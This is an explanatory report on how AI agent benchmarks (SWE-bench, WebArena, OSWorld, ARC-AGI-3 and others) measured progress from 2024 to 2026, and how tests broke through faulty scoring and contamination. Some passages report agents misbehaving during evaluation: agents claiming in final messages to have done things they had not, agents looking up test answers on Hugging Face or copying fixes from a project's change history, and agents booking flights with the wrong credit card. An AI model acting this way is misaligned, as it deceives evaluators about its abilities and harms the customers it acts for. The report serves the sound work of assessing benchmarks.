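Two benchmarks from late 2024 test whether agents can do the work of machine-learning engineers. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent might have to classify images or predict values in a table. Engineers at OpenAI chose the competitions from 586 candidates, and agents have 24 hours for each one (*AutoMLGen*, 2025). The evaluators split the data again into training and test portions, score the agent's predictions themselves, and look up where the score would have placed on the original leaderboard.

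The best agent combined OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold for this sort of work. It earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions, or about 13 of 75. A Kaggle bronze usually requires a place in roughly the top 10% of a large competition or the top 40% of a small one, so this was a strong result for a 2024 model, although the agent won no medal in most of the competitions.

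A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) claimed higher scores than every earlier system in its comparison, and interpreted the agent's gold medals as a sign that it can outdo most human machine-learning researchers on specific complex tasks. The medals are weak evidence for that because many Kaggle entrants are hobbyists, and top competitors often publish their solutions, which may then end up in a model's training data. On the other hand, the human entrants usually had weeks or months, not 24 hours.

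METR's RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in November 2024, allows a more direct comparison because people and agents attempted the same tasks under the same time limits. It has seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a training program or writing a fast routine for a graphics chip. Each comes with a working but poor solution that the participant tries to improve. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 people with machine-learning experience.

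The tasks measure different things, such as running time and accuracy, so METR converts every result to a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{starting result}}{\text{reference result} - \text{starting result}}$$

The starting solution scores 0, and a strong reference solution prepared in advance scores 1. If the starting solution is 40% accurate and the reference is 60% accurate, a participant who reaches 50% scores 0.5, and one who reaches 70% scores 1.5. About a quarter of the human attempts beat the reference.

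With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Agents can write and test a first solution within minutes, while people need time to understand the problem, but the agents gained much less from extra time.

METR estimated scores for long budgets by taking the best of several shorter attempts, so the 32-hour human figure represents four separate eight-hour attempts. A person who spent 32 hours building on their own progress would probably do better, in which case the test understates the human lead. Averages also hide some striking individual results, such as one agent writing a faster graphics-chip routine than any of the experts did.

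### Why software moved first

Software tasks have clear success criteria because tests can show whether a fix works. Success is especially clear on SWE-bench, which includes only changes that came with tests, and SWE-bench Verified also excludes unclear issues. Brand and Denain note that 87% of the Verified tasks are bug fixes, and that the shortest ones change five lines of code on average. They think near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects without help, but not that they can design systems or handle the vague requests engineers often receive.

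Clear scoring isn't enough by itself. RE-Bench has precise scores too, and experts still overtook the agents when both had more time.

Software also offers a huge amount of training data, because open-source projects publish their code, bug reports and fixes. Training on these teaches models how real projects work, but it also makes the tests easier than work on unfamiliar code. Nearly half of the Verified tasks come from the web framework Django, and about half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that current models have trained on these projects and even on the issues themselves.

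The third advantage is fast feedback. Devin solved 23% of 100 sampled tasks when Cognition showed it the hidden tests in advance, compared with 13.86% in the normal evaluation. In one case, running the test repeatedly helped Devin track down the fault. In another, Devin could pass only because the test revealed the exact error message required, so part of the gain came from extra information rather than faster feedback.

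Finally, programmers can do most of their work in text, which suits language models. Anthropic did not let Claude 3.5 Sonnet view images during its SWE-bench runs, which made some tasks from Matplotlib, a charting library, especially hard to debug. Yang and colleagues gave models a command line partly because the models of 2024 could not see well enough to use programs with windows, buttons and menus.

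## 2023–2026: progress on websites and desktop computers

To use websites and desktop software as people do, an agent has to find the right button on a screen, click it and notice what changed. In 2023 the best agent completed about 14% of the tasks in a test on realistic websites, and in 2024 the best agent completed about 12% of a set of desktop tasks. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of those desktop tasks, which typically take a person two minutes. It completed 20.6% of a new set of tasks that typically take a person 1.6 hours.

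### From recorded clicks to working websites

Early tests of web agents used simplified pages, such as a small imitation shop. Mind2Web, which Xiang Deng and colleagues released in June 2023, used real websites. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people demonstrated 2,000 tasks on 137 sites. But agents saw only saved copies of the pages, so they could not open pages the person had not visited. The scoring compared an agent's actions with the recorded ones, so an agent that reached the right flight through a menu would lose marks if the person had used the search box.

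A month later, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) released *WebArena*, which gave agents working websites instead. They chose the kinds of site by reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, then built an online shop, a discussion forum, a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab and the back office of an online store. They filled the sites with content from real ones and added a map, a calculator and a copy of the English Wikipedia. Evaluators run everything on their own machines, so each run can start from the same state and no site blocks the agent as a robot.

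WebArena has 812 tasks, which Zhou and colleagues made by filling in 241 templates. Tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, "Fork metaseq" means copying one project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" means finding and copying every project under the company's name.

### How WebArena checks a task

In one task, the agent must post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC", without being told where to post it. It has to open the forum, find the board for New York, open the form for a new post, write the question, submit it and stop. At each step it receives a text outline of the current page in which every button, link and field has a number, and it replies with a command such as "click [1582]".

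When the run ends, the scoring program checks that the latest post's address contains "/f/nyc" (the New York board) and that its text contains "a car in NYC". The agent passes if both are true, whatever route it took through the site.

This is much better than comparing clicks, but the rule can still give the wrong result. It would pass a post claiming that nobody needs a car in NYC, although the post asks nothing, and fail one that asks "Do I need a car in New York City?", which the user would be happy with.

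For tasks that ask for information, the answer must match the correct one exactly, contain certain words, or be judged by GPT-4 to mean the same as the correct one, depending on the task. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent passes by recognising this.

Five computer science students tried one task from each of 170 templates. They completed 78% and took 110 seconds per task on average. About half their failures came from misreading the request or leaving part of it out. GPT-4 completed 14.41% without an instruction to stop if a task looked impossible. With that instruction, it completed 11.7%, because it gave up on more than half of the possible tasks.

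### WebArena scores since 2023

Agents' progress on WebArena since then is hard to measure because later teams changed the tasks, the scoring or both. AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 recorded runs from five web suites, provides a useful check because people judged whether each run had succeeded. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares those judgements with the official scores.

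| Date | Agent | Tasks | Official rules | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | All 812 | 14.41% | Not reported |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | A sample | 25.6% | 42.3% |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A sample | 30.8% | 55.1% |
| June 2026 | Best agents, not named | Not given | 35–45% | Not reported |

The last row comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and looks out of date, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a reported score of 55% a year earlier.

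The official rules passed 30.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs, while people judged 55.1% successful, so the rules failed at least 44% of its successful runs. They also passed some failed runs, and across the models in the collection, people agreed with only 79% of the passes that the rules awarded on WebArena. Overall, the rules made agents look worse than they were, especially the better models.

The scoring method can change which model ranks first on VisualWebArena, a 2024 extension of WebArena whose tasks depend on pictures in the pages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 23.9% to 17.4% under the official rules, but human judges put GPT-4o ahead by 35.9% to 28.3%.

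Several teams have tried to repair WebArena, and one result is WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks. People completed only 78% of the original tasks, but Zhou and colleagues traced half of the human failures to misreadings and incomplete work. *WebATLAS* (2025) therefore goes too far when it justifies using WebArena-Lite on the grounds that many of the original tasks are impossible. WebArena-Lite also has scoring problems. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), for which people reviewed all 165 tasks, lists exact text matching, formatting rules, checks that cover only part of the result and differences in when agents stop. These can lead to different scores for agents that achieved the same thing.

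*Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a web agent, describes a different repair. The team corrected faulty tasks and replaced text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. They were especially worried about the 176 tasks in which an answer passes if it merely contains the right words. The changes are sensible, but the team decided how to mark its own agent, so the result is not comparable with GPT-4's 14.41%.

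WebArena-Verified, which El Hattami and colleagues published in 2025, still uses programs to score agents. According to *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), the programs check the agent's answer and a record of the browser's traffic with the site. For the New York question, that record would include the post the agent submitted. The programs give the same verdict every time, whereas a language model acting as judge may not. The evaluation in *Web$hell* (2026) covered only 789 of the 812 tasks, though, because the team could no longer download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require.

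### Why agents that scored 90% on one live test scored 30% on another

By early 2025 developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a suite of tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues doubted that agents were this capable and found two reasons for the high scores.

First, many of the tasks were easy and needed hardly any work on the site itself. WebVoyager used a language model to generate tasks from modified Mind2Web ones. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple search program that ran one Google query, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 randomly chosen WebVoyager tasks.

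Second, the scoring was lenient. A language model judged each run from the screenshots and the agent's final message, and agents often claimed in that message to have done things they had not. In a later comparison, verdicts reached this way matched people's on only 74% to 79% of runs, depending on the judge model.

Xue and colleagues then built a live test, Online-Mind2Web. They sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions, less than two years after publication. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related suite and wrote 75 new ones. The 300 tasks cover 136 websites. A task counts as easy if a person needs at most 5 steps, medium at 6 to 10 and hard at 11 or more. The search program solved 22% of a sample of these tasks, but only 3% of the hard ones.

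They tested six agents, starting each one on the right website and telling it not to use Google. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements.

| Agent | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's computer-use tool | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's computer-use tool | 29.0% |
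| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Three agents with newer designs had not improved on SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly had, completing 83% and 90% of the easy tasks. Across all six agents, success fell by 32 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15 from medium to hard.

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web both use live websites, so the gap between 90% and 61% comes from the choice of tasks and the judging. Xue and colleagues dropped sites with strong bot protection from Online-Mind2Web, which removes a major obstacle that agents face on the real web. But the benchmark also bans agents from using Google, a shortcut that users would welcome.

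More than half of Operator's errors involved filters or sorting, such as setting a price range or date wrongly or forgetting it. It was also slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* later ran two public scaffolds on the same tasks with 12 models. SeeAct with GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%, and cost $171 for the whole suite. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. The newer models didn't reach Operator's 61.3%, which suggests that much of Operator's lead came from OpenAI's work on the whole product, though differences in judging may also have contributed.

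### BrowseComp tests search

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, also tests agents on the web, but the task is to find facts that are hard to find. The agent has to search, read and combine clues, but not fill in forms, change settings or buy anything. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists them separately from computer-use scores. These results are good evidence that agents can do research online but weak evidence that they can operate a website.

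### OSWorld and its repairs

In April 2024, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld, which extended testing from the browser to the whole desktop. It has 369 tasks in office programs, an image editor, a web browser, a code editor and other everyday software. In a typical task, according to Epoch AI's review, the user asks for a green background in a picture that is already open, which takes six actions. A program checks only the final state of the machine, not the steps the agent took. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the agent should report that.

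College students completed about 72% of the tasks, taking a median of two minutes, while the best model at launch completed 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru, a reference site.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the suite then became less reliable. Car-rental and shopping sites began to block robots or changed their layout. In one task, the agent had to insert a picture "where my cursor is", but if the word processor opened slowly, the set-up program moved the cursor before the document had appeared. Other tasks rejected good solutions. In one, the agent had to set a new background in the code editor VS Code, and the only accepted answer was that this is impossible, but an extension can do it. In another, the agent had to join two tables, but the instructions didn't say what to do with the second header row.

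About ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 such problems. They replaced sites that blocked agents, moved booking dates further into the future and made the scoring programs accept several valid results. XLANG Lab then retested the leading agents on the repaired tasks, but kept the human score of 72% from the original study.

| Date | Version | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Original | Best model at launch | 12.24% |
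| October 2024 | Original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots only | 14.9% |
| July 2025 | Verified | GPT-4o | about 5% |
| July 2025 | Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| July 2025 | Verified | CoACT-1, an elaborate scaffold | 60.76% |
| June 2026 | Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |

The October 2024 score comes from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. The same model scored 22.0% in a separate "extended" setting, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended*.

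The July 2025 results are the most reliable comparison, because one team ran all the agents on the same version of the test. They show a large gain between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 that repairs to the test cannot explain. Comparisons across years are less reliable, because fixing a broken task raises scores even if the agents are no better. Epoch AI found that XLANG Lab's 2025 update had changed most task instructions, and that the lab had since changed another 10%. XLANG Lab says the update mainly changed the scoring.

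Epoch AI still found serious errors in about 10% of the repaired tasks. In one, a user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th, but the scoring program also requires a pick-up time of noon, which the user never mentioned. In another, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit", but the program accepts any amount of zooming out.

OSWorld scores may also exaggerate how well agents handle windows and menus, because part of the progress comes from better coding. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can do 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and can replace much of the clicking with short programs in another 30%. For instance, a person would click and drag to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet, but an agent can write a few lines of Python. The rules don't forbid this, and many users would not care.

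### OSWorld 2.0 and the two ways of scoring it

In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a guide to the company's claims system, finds receipts in the user's email and the matching payments on a banking site, and looks up the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the agent should ask before it submits. A program with a limited set of facts plays the user.

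The team built 31 websites for these tasks so that changes to real websites could not break the tasks. Two people completed each task to check that it was possible and that the scoring made sense. The team also looked for ways to earn points without doing the work.

A task has about 27 weighted checkpoints on average. If $s_i$ is the share of the points that an agent earns on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and there are $n$ tasks, the two scores are

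$$\text{full completion} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i = 1}{n} \qquad \text{partial score} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}$$

An agent that fills in the whole expense claim but misses the late email might earn 0.9 on the task. The 0.9 counts toward its partial score, but the task does not count as fully completed.

| Agent (up to 500 steps, June 2026) | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
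|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

Opus 4.8 finished about a fifth of the tasks and earned, on average, 43% of the points on the rest. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Opus 4.7 on the partial score but clearly worse on full completion, so the ranking can depend on which score is used. At these prices, Opus 4.8 cost about $350 per completed task. Full completion is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over a task without checking it, because finding the one wrong entry in an expense claim may take as long as filling in the whole claim.

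The agents usually knew how to use the programs. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or did not check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. None of the models compared by task length completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

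In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so it is comparable to June's partial score of 54.8%, not to the 20.6% full completion rate from that month. A partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any full completion rate from zero, if the agent left something undone in every task, to 72.6%, if it finished some tasks perfectly and earned nothing on the others.

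Even the comparison with 54.8% is only rough, because OpenAI used a later release of the tasks, from August, and only the subset that works without internet access. It also reported the best result across reasoning settings. Comparisons within OpenAI's own table are safer. On the same subset, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

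The best full-completion score on Steel.dev's public *OSWorld 2.0* tracker is 32.0%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and some partial scores exceed 75%. The tracker mixes results from different task releases, step limits and graders, so some of the rise from 20.6% may come from those differences. Scaffolds also vary. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, gives the agent a command line alongside the mouse and keyboard, which most of the official runs did not provide as a separate tool. Still, if 32.0% is roughly right, the best agents went from finishing a fifth of these tasks to about a third within a few months.

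### The pace compared with software

The best scores on SWE-bench Verified passed 60% in late 2024, and the best desktop agents reached 60% on OSWorld by July 2025, more than half a year later. The two sets of tasks are not equally hard, however. A typical OSWorld task takes a person two minutes, while many SWE-bench Verified tasks would take a developer between 15 minutes and an hour.

The gap is easier to see with one model on tasks of similar length. GPT-5.5 solved half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, in Vals AI's tests, but it completed only 13% of OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes 1.6 hours. Some of this gap, possibly a good part but probably not all, comes from differences between the tests. The software tasks come from well-known public projects that GPT-5.5 had probably trained on, while OSWorld 2.0 was new. An agent must also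 pass all of about 27 checkpoints to complete a typical OSWorld 2.0 task, and the two tests' time estimates come from different methods.

One likely cause of the real difference is that desktop work is harder to check. Software projects come with tests, which developers can use to train agents by reinforcement learning. Each desktop task needs its own scoring program, which someone has to write and keep working. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release and still had to fix over 300 problems later. It concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

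There are also fewer examples to learn from, because people rarely publish recordings of routine computer tasks such as filing expenses. In 2025 XLANG Lab attributed the success of the leading models mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers, which companies have to pay for or make themselves. General improvements in models also helped. OpenAI's o3, which had no special training for this work, scored at most 23% alone but 53% to 56% inside scaffolds that handled the clicking.

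Mistakes are also harder to notice on a screen than in code. Faulty code often crashes and prints an error message, but a shopping site with the wrong price filter shows an ordinary page of products. That may be why filters caused so many of Operator's failures and why agents on OSWorld 2.0 repaired so little of their own work.

Finally, nearly everything an agent needs for a SWE-bench task is in one issue and one code repository, whereas the facts for an expense claim are spread over an inbox, a bank account and an old form, and some change along the way. OSWorld 2.0 found that agents succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer, but that some tasks people find easy remained hard for agents. So the time a task takes a person may predict an agent's success less well in office work than in programming.

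## 2024–2026: how agent tests wore out and what replaced them

Within about two years of releasing SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, researchers had repaired or replaced all three. By 2026 the replacements were wearing out too, sometimes within months. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. In early September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

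### Saturation, contamination and faulty scoring

MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, is clearly saturated, although it tests answers rather than actions. According to Lee, the best score was 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but later models gained only a few points, reaching 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so the differences between them may be noise, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

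The first two ARC-AGI tests, from 2019 and 2025, show signs of contamination. Each visual puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, keeps the puzzles for official scoring private, so a model shouldn't be able to memorise them. However, the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a sign that Google's Gemini 3 had trained on ARC data. The model receives each grid as a table of digits, and the instructions mention neither ARC nor its colours. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

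The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones now require little adaptation. The clue is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

τ-bench is an example of faulty scoring. It tests customer-service agents, and some of its tasks for a simulated airline are impossible on purpose. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent should refuse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that returns only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running GPT-4o passed 35%.

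### Two reviews of test quality

Zhu and colleagues found the τ-bench fault while assessing ten popular agent suites with a checklist they had written. They checked for task validity (an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test) and outcome validity (the scoring program passes a run if and only if the agent did the task). The τ-bench airline tasks fail on task validity. Seven of the ten suites had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

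The errors varied widely in size. Loose text matching raised agents' scores on WebArena by 5.2%, while KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, overstated agents' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points. Some graders were so weak that an agent could get a perfect score without completing any tasks. The people who judged the WebArena runs described earlier mostly found the opposite error, successful runs that the rules had marked as failures, so a suite can be too lenient on some tasks and too strict on others.

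Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, who built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, focused more on how people run the tests. They ran 9 models on 9 suites in one system, with 21,730 runs in total, for about $40,000. Before that, only two of the nine suites had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold, so most comparisons between models were also comparisons between scaffolds.

They published the cost of every run alongside its accuracy, and taking cost into account sometimes changes which model looks best. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most of their comparisons.

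The team also used a language model to read the logs from four of the suites. Some agents had searched for the test's answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, instead of doing the task. In the τ-bench runs, some had booked flights with the wrong credit card. After paying for the runs, the team discovered that one scaffold for τ-bench contained leaked test data, and it discarded those results. Agents on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, are instructed not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer it had already found.

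Leaked answers are also a risk for GAIA. Mialon and colleagues published the answers to 166 of its questions, and an agent with web access might find them. Claude Opus 4's leaderboard score of 64.8% comes from those questions, so it is hard to know how much of it reflects research skill without checking the logs.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. Either the models had reached their limits or the remaining tasks were faulty. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they raised.

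At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | The tests for a fix to Pylint, a code checker, load a function called get_annotation, a name that the issue never mentions |
| Tests check for things the issue does not ask for | 18.8% | The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues at once. The task describes one, but the tests cover all three |
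| Other faults | 5.1% | |

Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks like the Pylint one from the original suite, and OpenAI's 93 reviewers had screened for them again in 2024, but some remained after both checks.

The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks OpenAI audited, all of which were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full suite of 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best models already scored 81%.

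The second finding was that models' training data contained the answers. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required edit_only, a new setting in the web framework Django, but the issue didn't clearly ask for it. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 correctly stated that Django had added the setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. Another model judged how much task-specific information came out, and a further check made sure GPT-5's questions hadn't given the answer away. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that the developers of the astronomy library Astropy had written in the code they changed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix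 from a task's ID alone.

OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model remembered, so the probes alone can't show how much memory raised the scores. Later results suggest that the effect was large. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 tasks (97%). Because it failed only 15, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible. A skilled programmer might guess some of the names and details that the tests require, but probably not for that many tasks.

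OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic still published a SWE-bench Verified score for Claude Opus 4.7 in April.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, drawn from both public and private code repositories. OpenAI ran its memory probes on the new suite and found far fewer signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. However, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

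OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the suite in July 2026, five months after making it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents that could run the tests reviewed the flagged tasks and, after a researcher checked their findings, the count of broken tasks was 200, or 27.4% of the public set. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks may be broken.

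As in the older suite, many tests were too strict or checked for unstated requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Some other tasks had misleading descriptions. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, or about 69.

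The top-scoring model, at 80.3%, passed about 587 tasks. The engineers count only 482 tasks as sound, so that model passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests could explain about 69 of those passes. To pass the others, the model would have had to guess the expected details or get them elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's change history.

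Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro but 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. After the switch, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, at 73.

OpenAI attributed the faults to the source of the tasks. Developers write issues and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, and a test in a pull request checks one particular change, not every valid solution. Instead of recommending another existing suite this time, OpenAI called for new ones that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

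### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the scaffold

The ARC Prize Foundation wrote the tasks for ARC-AGI-3 from scratch. They are small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, with no words or numbers. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can finish most of the games in a few minutes. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

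The score depends on the number of actions an agent needs, compared with the median for the people who finished the same level:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions by the median person}}{\text{actions by the agent}}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25% on a level. Taking fewer actions than the median earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels have more weight, so in a five-level game the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that completes all five levels with twice the median number of actions therefore scores 25%, while one that matches the median on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

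The low launch scores can mislead readers who don't know this formula. An agent that finished only the easy first level of each game, using five times as many actions as a human, would score about 0.27%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists launch scores from 0.00% to 0.37%. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average person in those trials would score 48% on the public games.

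GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

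OpenAI used the settings from its own products, which kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with "compaction", a summary of the older part of the record. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it uses the same set-up for every company so that comparisons are fair.

In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on private games in both ways. With its standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" instead uses OpenAI's system for keeping reasoning and summarising the record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown below.

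| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in the adapter, come from different effort settings, but the gap is more than 35 points at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard scaffold at maximum effort. It adds that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. In that scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

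The foundation had good reason to distrust special scaffolds. Early on, it hired researchers to build some for a few of the public games. With one scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The gain came from the researchers' strategies, which didn't carry over. But the Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, and it raised scores on games that the public has never seen.

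It is also closer to how people took the test, since people remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. So the 99.9% seems to be better evidence of what Astra can do in an unfamiliar game, while the 62.7% seems better for comparing it with other companies' models.

A developer could have trained the model on many similar games, a problem the foundation suspected with its earlier puzzles, and neither score rules this out. The foundation considers the result meaningful progress but not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. The test has 55 games, and even the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

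By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapter, at a cost of $4,100, and 70.3% in the standard scaffold, according to foundation figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

### What the replacements changed and what they left unsolved

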